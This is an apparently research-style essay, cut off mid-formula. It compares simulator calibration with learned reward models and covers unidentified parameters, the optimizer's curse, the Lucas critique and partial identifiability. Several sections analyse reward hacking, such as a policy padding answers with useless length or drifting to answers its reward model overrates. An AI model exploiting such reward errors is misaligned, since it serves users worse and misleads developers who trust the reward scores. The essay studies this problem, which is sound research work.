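People who understand a machine usually know something about how their simulator fails. The designers of the simple machine know that friction takes nothing when the machine is idle, that it hardly matters at very low effort, and that it takes more as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan turned this into four conditions on the Gaussian process:

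- the discrepancy is zero at x = 0;
- its slope is also zero at x = 0;
- its slope is negative at x = 0.5;
- its slope is negative at x = 1.5.

Under this constrained prior, the average estimate of β rose to 0.641 with 31 measurements and 0.638 with 61, according to figures quoted in Li and Xiong's 2022 paper.

Much of the information about β comes from the constraint that the discrepancy has zero slope at zero. The slope of the real curve there equals β plus the slope of the discrepancy, so under this constraint β equals the slope of the real curve, which can be estimated from measurements close to zero. A value such as 0.533 would require the discrepancy to start with a slope of 0.117, which the constraint rules out. This constraint comes from an understanding of friction, not from the measurements, so the result is consistent with the proof that the data alone cannot identify β.

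Li and Xiong reasonably object that such conditions are hard to obtain in practice, since they are precise statements about the derivatives of an unknown function. The simple machine example shows that the right knowledge can make it possible to recover the parameter, but not that people usually have that knowledge. The people who wrote the machine's constraints had also invented its real curve. With a climate model, a scientist may know that the treatment of clouds is crude without knowing whether it makes the simulated temperature too high or too low, let alone how the error changes with carbon dioxide.

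### L2 calibration and orthogonal discrepancies

Another response is to define the parameter so that the data identify it. Tuo and Wu developed L2 calibration for this purpose in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015). It targets the parameter value that gives the smallest total squared error between the simulated and real curves. The method first estimates the real curve from the measurements alone, then finds the parameter value whose simulated curve is closest to that estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, no method that leaves the shape of the real curve open can estimate this target more precisely from large samples.

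How far this target lies from the physical value depends on the shape of the discrepancy. Suppose that the simulator's output is θg(x) for some known function g, and that reality is θ_true × g(x) + δ(x). Minimizing the squared difference gives

best-fitting θ = θ_true + (∫ g(x)δ(x)dx) / (∫ g(x)²dx).

The two values agree only if the integral of g times δ is zero, so they can differ even when the discrepancy averages to zero. In one of Li and Xiong's examples, reality is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the simulator is θx. The sine wave averages to zero over this range, but it is positive in the first half and negative in the second, where x is larger and a change in slope has more effect. The formula therefore gives 3 − 3/(2π), or about 2.52, although the physical value is 3.

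Their other examples show similar gaps. For a spring whose simulator ignores resistance, the best-fitting elasticity is 1.76 and the true one is 2. For Plumlee's falling ball, with the initial velocity known, the best-fitting gravitational acceleration is 7.41 and the true one is 10. For the simple machine, measured from 0.2 to 4, the best-fitting β is 0.566.

Plumlee builds the same idea into Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. At the best-fitting parameter value, a small change in the parameter can't improve the fit, so whatever discrepancy is left must satisfy

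∫ (∂f/∂θ) × δ(x)dx = 0,

where ∂f/∂θ is the rate at which the simulator's output changes with the parameter. Mathematicians call two functions orthogonal when the integral of their product is zero. Plumlee's prior allows only discrepancies that are orthogonal to the simulator's rate of change, which prevents the discrepancy from doing the parameter's job. It takes an ordinary Gaussian process and conditions it on the integral being zero. A given real curve then generally fits with only one parameter value, and a modeller no longer gets an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of correlation rule however much data arrives.

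In the simple machine, ∂f/∂θ is x, so the prior requires the integral of x times the discrepancy to be zero. The true discrepancy is negative everywhere, which makes that integral negative. Plumlee's prior therefore rules out the combination of the true β and the true discrepancy before any data arrive.

Plumlee's paper deliberately makes no distinction between physical and tuning parameters. It treats every parameter as determined by reality, the simulator and the user's chosen measure of fit. That measure can include errors in the curve's slope as well as its height, or give more weight to some conditions than to others. A user who gave nearly all the weight to very low effort would get a β close to 0.65. But choosing those weights requires knowing that the simulator is most accurate at low effort, the same kind of knowledge used in the constrained prior.

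Xie and Xu estimate the best-fitting parameter value in another way in *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018). They put a Gaussian process prior on the real curve itself, draw many possible curves from the posterior and find the parameter value that fits each one best. In their tests, Plumlee's method gave comparable results but took much longer to run. This agreement suggests that the computations are sound, but it provides no evidence about the physical value, because both methods estimate the best-fitting one.

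These methods are well suited to tuning parameters, where only the best-fitting value matters. They are less suited to extrapolation because the value they estimate depends on where people took measurements. For the same machine, the best-fitting β is 0.605 over one range and 0.529 over another. Li and Xiong (2026) warn that identifying a best-fitting parameter does not guarantee reliable extrapolation. They propose separating the discrepancy that remains at the true parameter value from the error caused by using a wrong value, but this again requires assumptions about that discrepancy.

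### Calibration by Gibbs posteriors

Woody and colleagues argue that someone who wants physical parameters for use elsewhere doesn't need to estimate the discrepancy at all, since its estimate improves only interpolation. They replace the usual Bayesian update with a Gibbs posterior:

posterior probability of θ is proportional to exp(−w × misfit) × prior probability of θ.

The misfit can be any measure of the distance between the simulator's output and the data, such as the sum of squared differences. The number w sets how strongly the data count, so increasing it moves the posterior from close to the prior to a narrow range around the best fit. *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021) likewise starts from a measure of misfit and does not require the simulator to match reality at any parameter value.

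Woody and colleagues choose w by simulation, because the ordinary statistical choice treats each measurement as independent information, which is unsafe when the simulator is wrong. They draw a parameter value, a discrepancy and some noise from distributions that express their assumptions, generate artificial data from them, and compute the interval that each candidate w would produce. They repeat this many times and pick the w whose 95 per cent intervals contain the drawn parameter value about 95 per cent of the time. If they expect large and erratic discrepancies, the chosen w is small and the intervals are wide.

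They tested four methods on the simple machine with 60 measurements. The last column of the table below gives each interval for β multiplied by 6, which is what the simulator alone would predict at x = 6. The real output there is 3.00.

| Method | 95 per cent interval for β (truth 0.65) | Simulator's output at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 0.56 to 0.57 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.48 to 0.58 | 2.88 to 3.48 |
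| Data discounted for correlated errors | 0.43 to 0.70 | 2.58 to 4.20 |
| Gibbs posterior with an assumed discrepancy | 0.58 to 0.70 | 3.48 to 4.20 |

The third method, from Brown and Hund (2018), gives the data less weight when neighbouring errors are similar. Here they are so similar that the 60 measurements count as only 1.4 independent ones. The resulting interval contains the true β but is very wide.

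For the fourth method, Woody and colleagues assumed no discrepancy over the lowest third of the range and a shift of up to 0.4 over the rest. The resulting interval is narrower and still contains the true value. But they based the assumption on the known size of the discrepancy, and they concede that the example is contrived and that the method would perform poorly without such information. In their view, every calibration method needs assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate parameters accurately.

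They also applied the method to tantalum, a metal whose behaviour under extreme pressure engineers want to predict. In nine experiments, a powerful electrical pulse sent a stress wave through a sample, and instruments recorded the velocity of its far surface. The researchers wanted to estimate a parameter that describes how the metal's resistance to compression changes with pressure. No parameter values reproduced the recorded velocity curves exactly. Because each curve is smooth, analysts can sample it at as many points as they like, and if they ignored the discrepancy, they could make the estimated uncertainty arbitrarily small by sampling more. To allow the discrepancy to differ between experiments, the researchers calibrated each experiment separately and then combined the results.

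### The discrepancy outside the data

The table for the simple machine also shows that finding the right parameter isn't enough for extrapolation. The Gibbs interval contains the true β, yet every value in it makes the simulator overestimate the output at x = 6. At the true value of 0.65, the simulator predicts 3.90, which is 0.90 too high. The error is only 0.20 at 0.533, because that wrong value makes up for some of the friction the simulator omits.

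The same happens with Plumlee's falling ball. The true initial velocity is −1 metre per second and the true gravitational acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, but values of −1.5 and 6 fit the first second of the fall better. After 1.5 seconds the real ball is 0.14 metres above the ground, while the model predicts 1 metre below ground with the better-fitting values and 4.75 metres below with the true ones.

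The true values do better when the discrepancy disappears. In a vacuum, the ball will be 2 metres above the ground after one second, as the simulator predicts with the true values. The well-fitting values predict 3.5 metres because they include the effect of air. O'Hagan notes that people expect physical parameters to extrapolate better than tuned ones. The two examples show why this expectation holds only when the modeller knows what the discrepancy will be in the new setting, whether it vanishes or follows a known law of drag.

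Knowing how the discrepancy behaves within the range of the data is not enough for extrapolation. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's constraints on the simple machine apply at x = 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the measurements stop at x = 4. At x = 6 the discrepancy is −0.90, more than twice its largest size in the measured range. If the updated Gaussian process had returned to zero by x = 6, the improved estimate of 0.641 would give a prediction of 3.85, which is worse than the 3.20 from the unconstrained analysis.

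O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation requires everything needed to estimate the physical parameter, plus good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging". The difficulty arises with other priors too. A second machine might match the first in every measurement up to x = 4 and then overheat and stop at x = 5. No analysis of those measurements could tell the two machines apart, so an engineer predicting the output at x = 6 would need to know something about overheating.

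## The case that optimization makes reward models different

When engineers extrapolate with a simulator, they usually choose the new conditions independently of its predictions. For example, a job may need a certain effort, say x = 6, so they use the simulator to predict how much work the machine will do at that effort. When developers train a policy against a reward model, the new conditions depend on the reward model's own predictions. Training moves the policy toward the answers with the highest scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

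Hence the argument that unidentified parameters are more dangerous in a reward model than in a simulator that people use only for prediction. It has four premises:

1. People's judgments don't determine the true reward, because many reward functions fit them equally well.
2. Reward functions that fit the judgments equally well can disagree about answers unlike the ones people judged.
3. Training against a learned reward leads the policy to such answers, and in particular to those that the learned reward overrates.
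4. The harder developers optimize, the larger this overestimate becomes.

If these premises are true, a reward model may predict people's judgments almost perfectly and still be a poor target for training. Premises 1 and 2 also hold for many simulators, so the difference between the two fields depends mainly on premises 3 and 4.

### Premise 1: judgments do not determine the true reward

Reward learning has the same structure as calibration:

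| Calibrating a simulator | Fitting a reward model |
|---|---|
| Conditions of a measurement | A prompt and the answers to it |
| Measurements | People's judgments |
| Physical parameter | True reward |
| Model discrepancy | Human error and bias |

Human error belongs beside the discrepancy because much of it is systematic. A person may overlook a mistake deep in a long proof, or prefer an answer because it sounds confident, and asking more people doesn't average such errors away. Write r for the true reward and b for the bias in a comparison. Then

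log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + b(y₁, y₂).

Unlimited judgments would determine the left side of the equation for every pair that people compare. But any reward function r would still satisfy the equation exactly if b were defined as the remainder. Likewise, any θ satisfies Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation if δ is defined as the remainder.

The Bradley–Terry model sets b to zero. This identifies the differences in reward between the answers people compared, but only by assuming that people make no systematic errors. If people overrate confident-sounding answers by one unit, the learned reward for those answers will be one unit too high, however many judgments the developers collect.

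*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone don't identify the rewards of people who don't weigh every comparison carefully. In its model, a choice depends on the rewards and on the person's attention and defaults. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data. So without further assumptions, a Bayesian prior, a larger neural network or more judgments of the same kind can't recover the reward that people would express after deliberation.

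The best-known result, from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), concerns behaviour in general. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. It proves that knowing what the person would do in every situation rules out no reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

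That planner is absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. They then consider some explanations that nobody would believe:

- the person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the observed behaviour;
- the person always takes the most rewarding action, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
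- the person always takes the least rewarding action, and that same reward has its sign reversed.

Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, and each of these programs is barely longer than a description of that behaviour. An account of the person's real goals and biases would be longer. For any such account, there is also another almost as long in which the person has the opposite goals and plans to get the worst result by those goals. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in a contrived language.

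The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward, because the policy they choose could have high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the value the policy achieves. By an earlier theorem, whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so observing it can't rule that one out. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of their behaviour.

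Steinhardt and Evans give a more ordinary example in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour.) Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one unit of effort, finishing it brings her an unknown reward, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the ninth.

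Steinhardt and Evans estimated Alice's reward using two models of how she plans. The first treats her as rational apart from random mistakes. After she has put off writing the paper for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to random mistakes, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs far more weight than slightly later ones. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. On day six, an assistant that relied on the first model might help her forget about the paper, while one that relied on the second might remind her of the deadline.

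The obvious objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's result is that people do know something about each other's rationality. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues that everyday observations rule out the strange cases. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong answers that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, and adding enough assumptions to exclude them all amounts to writing out the person's values by hand. The commenter still suspects that a few natural assumptions would leave only a small proportion of harmful reward functions.

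Neither side has shown how many assumptions are enough. The theorem proves that some are necessary, just as Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan needed facts about friction to recover the efficiency of their simple machine. It doesn't prove that good assumptions are hard to find, and Armstrong tries to supply them in later research. The defensible form of premise 1 is therefore the moderate claim that judgments, together with what people can confidently assume about human error, narrow down the reward without settling it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly describes the learned reward as "partially identified" and limited to the kinds of answers that the comparisons cover.

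Reward models are at a disadvantage compared with calibrated simulators because developers want the reward without the bias, whereas modellers calibrating a simulator usually want to predict the sum of simulator and discrepancy. People choose according to the sum of reward and bias, so even within the range of the data, a perfect prediction of their judgments includes their errors.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many situations, including ones that have never occurred. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. The difference between predicting behaviour and identifying values stops mattering only for developers who aim to produce answers that people will approve of, whether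 or not the approval is well founded.

### Premise 2: rewards that fit equally well can disagree elsewhere

Some ambiguity in a reward model, such as the undetermined constant in each prompt's scores, is harmless. Premise 2 requires reward functions that agree on the judged answers but disagree on other answers that a policy could produce.

Suppose that answers differ in quality and in length, each measured in some unit, and that people care only about quality. The true reward is then

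1 × quality + 0 × length.

Suppose also that in every pair of answers people compare, the better answer is longer, and the difference in length equals the difference in quality. A reward model with weight a on quality and weight c on length then predicts each choice from (a + c) times that difference. Even unlimited judgments therefore determine only the sum a + c, which is 1.

Developers need some way to choose one pair of weights. They often use a ridge penalty, which favours weights with a small sum of squares and acts like a prior centred on zero. With plentiful data, the weights still sum to 1, and the penalty splits that total equally, so quality and length each get 0.5. This reward model predicts every comparison of the usual kind as well as the true reward does. But a policy that adds 10 units of length and no quality gains 5 in learned reward and nothing in true reward. If people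 dislike padding, the true weights might be 1.5 for quality and −0.5 for length, which fit the same judgments, and the same change would lower the true reward by 5.

The equal division depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the developers had measured length in units half as large, the same penalty would have given the same extra length a value of 8 instead of 5. In calibration terms, the weight on length is prior-dependent, and the units partly determine the prior.

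Premise 2 would fail in this example if a policy could never lengthen an answer without improving it by the same amount, because every pair of weights that sums to 1 would then give any particular answer the same score. The ambiguity becomes harmful because language models can easily write longer answers that are no better.

So far the right and wrong rewards have fitted equally well, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that the wrong one may fit better. In their example, someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts the right action on 99 per cent of the days. A model that includes the goal would be right every day if it also represented exactly how the work leads there, but a few small errors in that part could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Developers who picked the more accurate model would then have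 the wrong reward. The mistake would show if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would still predict dull work.

One objection is that the way people work reveals their goals, so a model with the right goal would predict finer details more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on. In language modelling, they note, models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models that used the tree structure from linguistic theory.

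### Premise 3: optimization favours overrated answers

When a reward model is applied without optimization to answers unlike those in the data, some scores will be too high and others too low. If the errors average zero, the average score of a random sample of such answers will be about right. Choosing the answer with the highest score tends to favor answers whose scores are too high, so the errors of the chosen answers no longer average zero.

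Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Let v₁, v₂, … be the true values of several options and e₁, e₂, … the estimates, each of which is correct on average. Call the option with the highest estimate s and the option with the highest true value t. Then

e_s − v_s ≥ e_s − v_t ≥ e_t − v_t.

The first inequality holds because v_t is at least as large as v_s, and the second because e_s is at least as large as e_t. The right-hand side averages to zero over the errors in the estimates, because which option is t doesn't depend on those errors. The left-hand side is the disappointment of someone who picks the highest estimate, so their average disappointment can't be negative, and in practice it is nearly always positive.

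Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives this proof and reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly the best, because that option then usually has the highest estimate. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. If every option's estimate has the same error, even one that varies between occasions, selection adds no bias.

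Training a policy amounts to comparing an enormous number of answers, but that number matters less than the fact that a reward model's errors are larger for answers unlike those in its data. Even with a million equally good options, the highest-scoring one is overrated by only about 4.9 standard deviations on average. Suppose instead that 100 familiar answers have score errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all 200 are equally good. The highest score will almost certainly belong to an unfamiliar answer, and that answer will be overrated by about 5 on average. An unfamiliar answer picked at random would have an average error of zero. In this example, selecting for a high score also selects for unfamiliarity. Liu and colleagues likewise note that optimizing against a reward model concentrates on answers whose reward error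 is large and positive.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior and picks the option with the highest posterior mean. The posterior mean accounts for the chance that a high estimate is due to luck, so the selected option's value no longer falls short of expectations on average. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, which is a serious question for reward models.

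In the length example, the weight of 0.5 is already a posterior mean, under a prior that treats the two weights alike. If developers faced many such problems, with true weights distributed as the prior assumes, adding 10 units of length would gain 5 in true reward on average. But where the data are uninformative, the Bayesian remedy can only be as good as the prior. The developers have one group of people to satisfy and no evidence that the prior describes them.

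### Premise 4: harder optimization makes the overestimate larger

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how the shift grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose that the reference policy pads one answer in a thousand with 10 useless units of length, and that its answers are otherwise equally good. The learned reward scores a padded answer 5 higher than the rest. If the penalty's coefficient is 1, the best policy pads 13 per cent of its answers, and the average learned reward rises by about 0.6. If the coefficient is 0.5, the best policy pads 96 per cent, and the average learned reward rises by about 4.8. The true reward doesn't change in either case.

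In that example padding is only useless. The simple machine shows how optimization can do damage. Suppose that the machine's owner can sell each unit of work for 1 and pays 0.5 for each unit of effort. The owner fits the straight-line simulator to measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4 and gets β = 0.565. The simulator's error is below 0.1 everywhere in that range. Predicted profit is

0.565x − 0.5x = 0.065x,

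which rises without end, so the owner always chooses the highest effort the machine allows. Actual profit is

0.65x / (1 + x/20) − 0.5x.

It reaches its maximum of 0.197 at an effort of about 2.8, falls to zero at 6 and is negative beyond that.

| Highest effort allowed | Profit predicted with β = 0.565 | Profit predicted with the true β, 0.65 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
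| 6 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.50 | −0.67 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 3.00 | −3.50 |

With effort capped at 20, the owner expects a profit of 1.3 and loses 3.5. A customer who asked how the machine would perform at x = 20 would get an equally bad prediction, but customers might rarely ask. The owner chooses 20 because the simulator predicts the highest profit there. Each increase in the cap also raises the predicted profit and lowers the actual one, so the owner will think profit is improving until someone checks the actual figures.

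With effort capped at 4, the owner earns 0.167, compared with a best possible 0.197. The same simulator with the same wrong parameter is almost harmless when the search is limited to the range of the data.

Premise 4 does not always hold. If the real machine became more efficient at high effort, the owner would go to 20 and get a better result than predicted. If the true weights in the length example were 0.2 on quality and 0.8 on length, adding length would raise the true reward by more than the learned reward predicts. The overestimate grows with optimization when errors get larger away from the data and the search can select points where they are positive. The optimizer's curse gives a reason to expect this, but only experiments can show how much this happens in trained policies.

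### Knowing the true parameter is not enough

The owner would have lost money even with the true value of β. With β = 0.65, the owner would expect a profit of 3.0 at x = 20 but lose 3.5. As with the prediction at x = 6, identifying the parameter makes the error larger.

Knowing the true value of β can also make the decision worse. If effort costs 0.6 a unit, an owner who believes β is 0.565 expects to lose money at any effort and leaves the machine off, giving up only the 0.02 it could have earned at low effort. An owner who knows β is 0.65 runs the machine at 20 and expects to earn 1.0, but loses 5.5.

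The lesson only partly applies to reward models. The machine's output depends on friction as well as on β, so an owner who knows only β is still missing something that affects profit. Human bias affects judgments but not the true reward, so developers who somehow knew the true reward of every possible answer could safely optimize it without knowing anything about people's errors.

They might realistically learn something narrower, such as how much people value extra length in answers of ordinary length. Suppose that more detail helps at first and then becomes tedious. A reward model linear in length could have the right weight for ordinary answers and still reward a policy for writing ever longer ones. To optimize safely over all lengths, developers would need to know how the value of length changes beyond the answers people have judged, just as the owner needs to know about friction beyond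 x = 4.

### The Lucas critique

Economists made a similar argument decades before anyone trained a reward model. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt compares an economist who wants to know the effect of a new policy with a developer who wants to know people's values. Neither the effect nor the values appear in the data, and a model can predict the observed variables well while still being wrong about them. Steinhardt distinguishes this problem from overfitting, which more data would fix.

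The two fields also share their mathematics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces direct preference optimization back to Daniel McFadden's model of consumer choice, through later work on inferring rewards from behaviour. It warns that optimizing for preferences is not an analysis of people's welfare unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) directed the critique at the large economic models of the time, which predicted the economy's next state from its current state, the government's policy and parameters θ estimated from past data. Economists used these models to make short-term forecasts and to simulate alternative policies with θ held fixed. Lucas accepted that the forecasts were good but denied that they were evidence for the policy simulations. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and adjusting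 them for recent errors. With such corrections, a model whose parameters drift can forecast the next quarter well without providing any information about the long-run effects of a policy.

He also explained why the parameters drift. They summarize decisions by households and firms, which depend on what these people expect, and a new policy changes what it is sensible to expect. In Lucas's example, suppliers see the price of their own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose that each unexpected percentage point raises output by 0.5 per cent, and that people have come to expect inflation of 2 per cent. Past data then follow the line

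output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

Officials who trust this line might aim for permanent inflation of 10 per cent, hoping for 4 per cent more output. Once people expect 10 per cent, the constant in the equation changes from −1 to −5 and the extra output disappears.

Such errors can be large. Lucas compared the effect of an investment tax credit that firms believe to be permanent, as the standard method assumed, with the effect of one they regard as temporary. Firms hurry to invest before a temporary credit ends. He calculated that, with plausible interest and depreciation rates, frequent, short-lived credits could stimulate investment about seven times as much as a credit firms believe to be permanent.

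As in premise 3, the person who uses the model causes the change in conditions that makes it fail. Lucas noted that the founders of econometrics, including Marschak, had largely anticipated his criticisms.

But Lucas's mechanism is different. In his argument, people respond to the policy, and their response changes the true relationships that the economist is modeling. His criticism would therefore apply even to an economist who had known every parameter exactly before the policy changed. The machine example and the argument about reward models both assume that the true curve or reward stays fixed while the search moves to a region where the fitted model is wrong.

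The Lucas critique also does not depend on the optimizer's curse. A government that changed its policy at random would still alter people's expectations and invalidate its model. Officials who searched for the policy with the highest predicted output would face the optimizer's curse as well. On the fitted line, output always rises with inflation, so, like the machine's owner, they would choose the highest setting they were allowed.

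Lucas's problem can also affect reward models if the people who supply the judgments respond to the policy. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an optimized policy can change the comparisons that developers collect later. For example, people who have read thousands of polished answers may come to expect polish, or to distrust it. A reward model fitted to their earlier choices would be out of date even for familiar answers.

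If the true reward is fixed, judgments of the new answers can correct the reward model where it is wrong. If people's responses depend on the policy, old and new judgments may not describe the same behaviour, so a modeller has to learn how the responses vary with the policy. Lucas thought economists could do this only for policies that follow stable rules the public understands.

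## The case that the ambiguity is harmless or can be contained

Optimizing a learned reward may be safe even if judgments do not determine the true reward. The undetermined part of the reward may not affect which policy is best. Where it does, developers may be able to keep the policy from changing enough for the ambiguity to matter.

### Ambiguity that does not change the best policy

The undetermined constant in each prompt's scores cancels out of the best policy under a KL penalty. In full, the formula for that policy is

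π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the change cancels. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the same for the models economists use to describe people's choices over time.

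The best policy depends only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 101 and 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each difference is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. So if the model is right and people compare all the answers, the data identify the best policy without identifying the reward. This is another application of Marschak's principle, because the decision depends only on a combination of parameters that the data determine.

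Tasks with several steps allow more harmless changes. In such a task, a policy takes an action in some state, receives a reward, reaches a new state and acts again. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its size, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for states that end the task. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

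to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′. This change is known as potential shaping. The potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the total for a whole sequence changes only by −Φ(starting state), whatever the policy does.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot can reach its charger by two routes. The direct route takes one step and earns a reward of 8. The corridor route takes two steps, which earn 0 and then 10, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the starting point is then given a potential of 4 and the corridor a potential of 10, the direct step earns 8 − 4 = 4, entering the corridor earns 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and leaving it earns 10 − 10 = 0. The corridor route is better by 1 under both reward functions, even though they reward each step quite differently.

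For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each new piece of text is a step. Potential shaping changes the reward for each piece, but it shifts the total reward by the same amount for every finished answer to a given prompt.

### Which data leave only harmless ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities are harmless for which kinds of data. A use tolerates the ambiguity if any two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data always give the same result in that use. The table shows the paper's results for finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

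| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of an expert who uses all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Choices of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
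| Error-free comparisons of whole sequences | All of the row above, the scale of the reward and sometimes more | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over sequences | Potential shaping as for noisy comparisons; rewards of unreachable steps; the scale of the reward | Yes |

Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose outcome A has reward 2, outcome C has reward 0, and B lies somewhere between. A policy must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, which gives an expected reward of 1. The certain option is better if B's reward is 1.5 and worse if it is 0.5, but error-free judges rank the outcomes A, B, C in both cases. Noisy judges would prefer B to C 82 per cent of the time if B's reward is 1.5 and 62 per cent of the time if it is 0.5, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the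 size of the difference.

These results are a serious objection to the claim that unidentified rewards are dangerous in general. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the data, and the same behaviour may be optimal under all of them.

### Where these results stop

Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and people whose choices follow the assumed formula exactly. Their positive results also concern a fixed environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and each has a true reward of 1. An expert's choices can't rule out rewards of 11 and −9, which have the same average. If the probability of the first outcome later rises to 60 per cent, the true average is still 1, but the average of the alternative rewards is 3.

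Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function gives the action that average and fits the expert's choices equally well. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. Noisy comparisons of whole sequences mostly avoid this problem because they distinguish between outcomes. But they do not determine the rewards of steps that were impossible when people made the comparisons, such as a language model's use of a tool that it did not yet have.

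Another limit is the noise scale. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula is

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s),

where s measures how erratic the judges are. A reward difference of 2 with s = 2 produces the same choices as a difference of 1 with s = 1. Researchers usually set s to 1 by convention, as Kang does. If s is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the order of the answers is still right, and developers can compensate by changing β. No single β can compensate if s varies between prompts. Suppose that judges are consistent about spelling and erratic about medical advice. The learned differences between medical answers will be too small, and training will improve those answers too little compared with the spelling.

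Coverage is a more serious limit. In these theorems, "unlimited data" means that people compare every possible pair of sequences many times. In the example where longer answers were always better, people never compared a padded answer with an unpadded one of the same quality, so the data left the weight on length undetermined, and that weight affected the best policy.

The assumed formula for human error can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of how behaviour reflects preferences will be somewhat misspecified. They therefore ask how much misspecification reward learning can tolerate. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced these errors.

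Some guarantees hold even when the model is misspecified. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, fitted to an expert's demonstrations in a known environment. The resulting policy approaches the best imitation of the expert that any such reward can produce. The gap, measured by KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the expert never visits some states. But like L2 calibration, the method converges on the best fit, which need not be the true reward.

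### Bounding the error of the optimized policy

The other defence is that developers can limit the harm even though the learned reward is wrong in ways that matter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimization pushes a policy toward answers that the reward data barely cover. But developers choose how strongly to optimize, and they can calculate how much harm a given amount of optimization can do.

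For a given prompt, let e(y) be the learned reward of answer y minus its true reward. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio, which is how many times as often the optimized policy gives that answer as the reference policy does. Then

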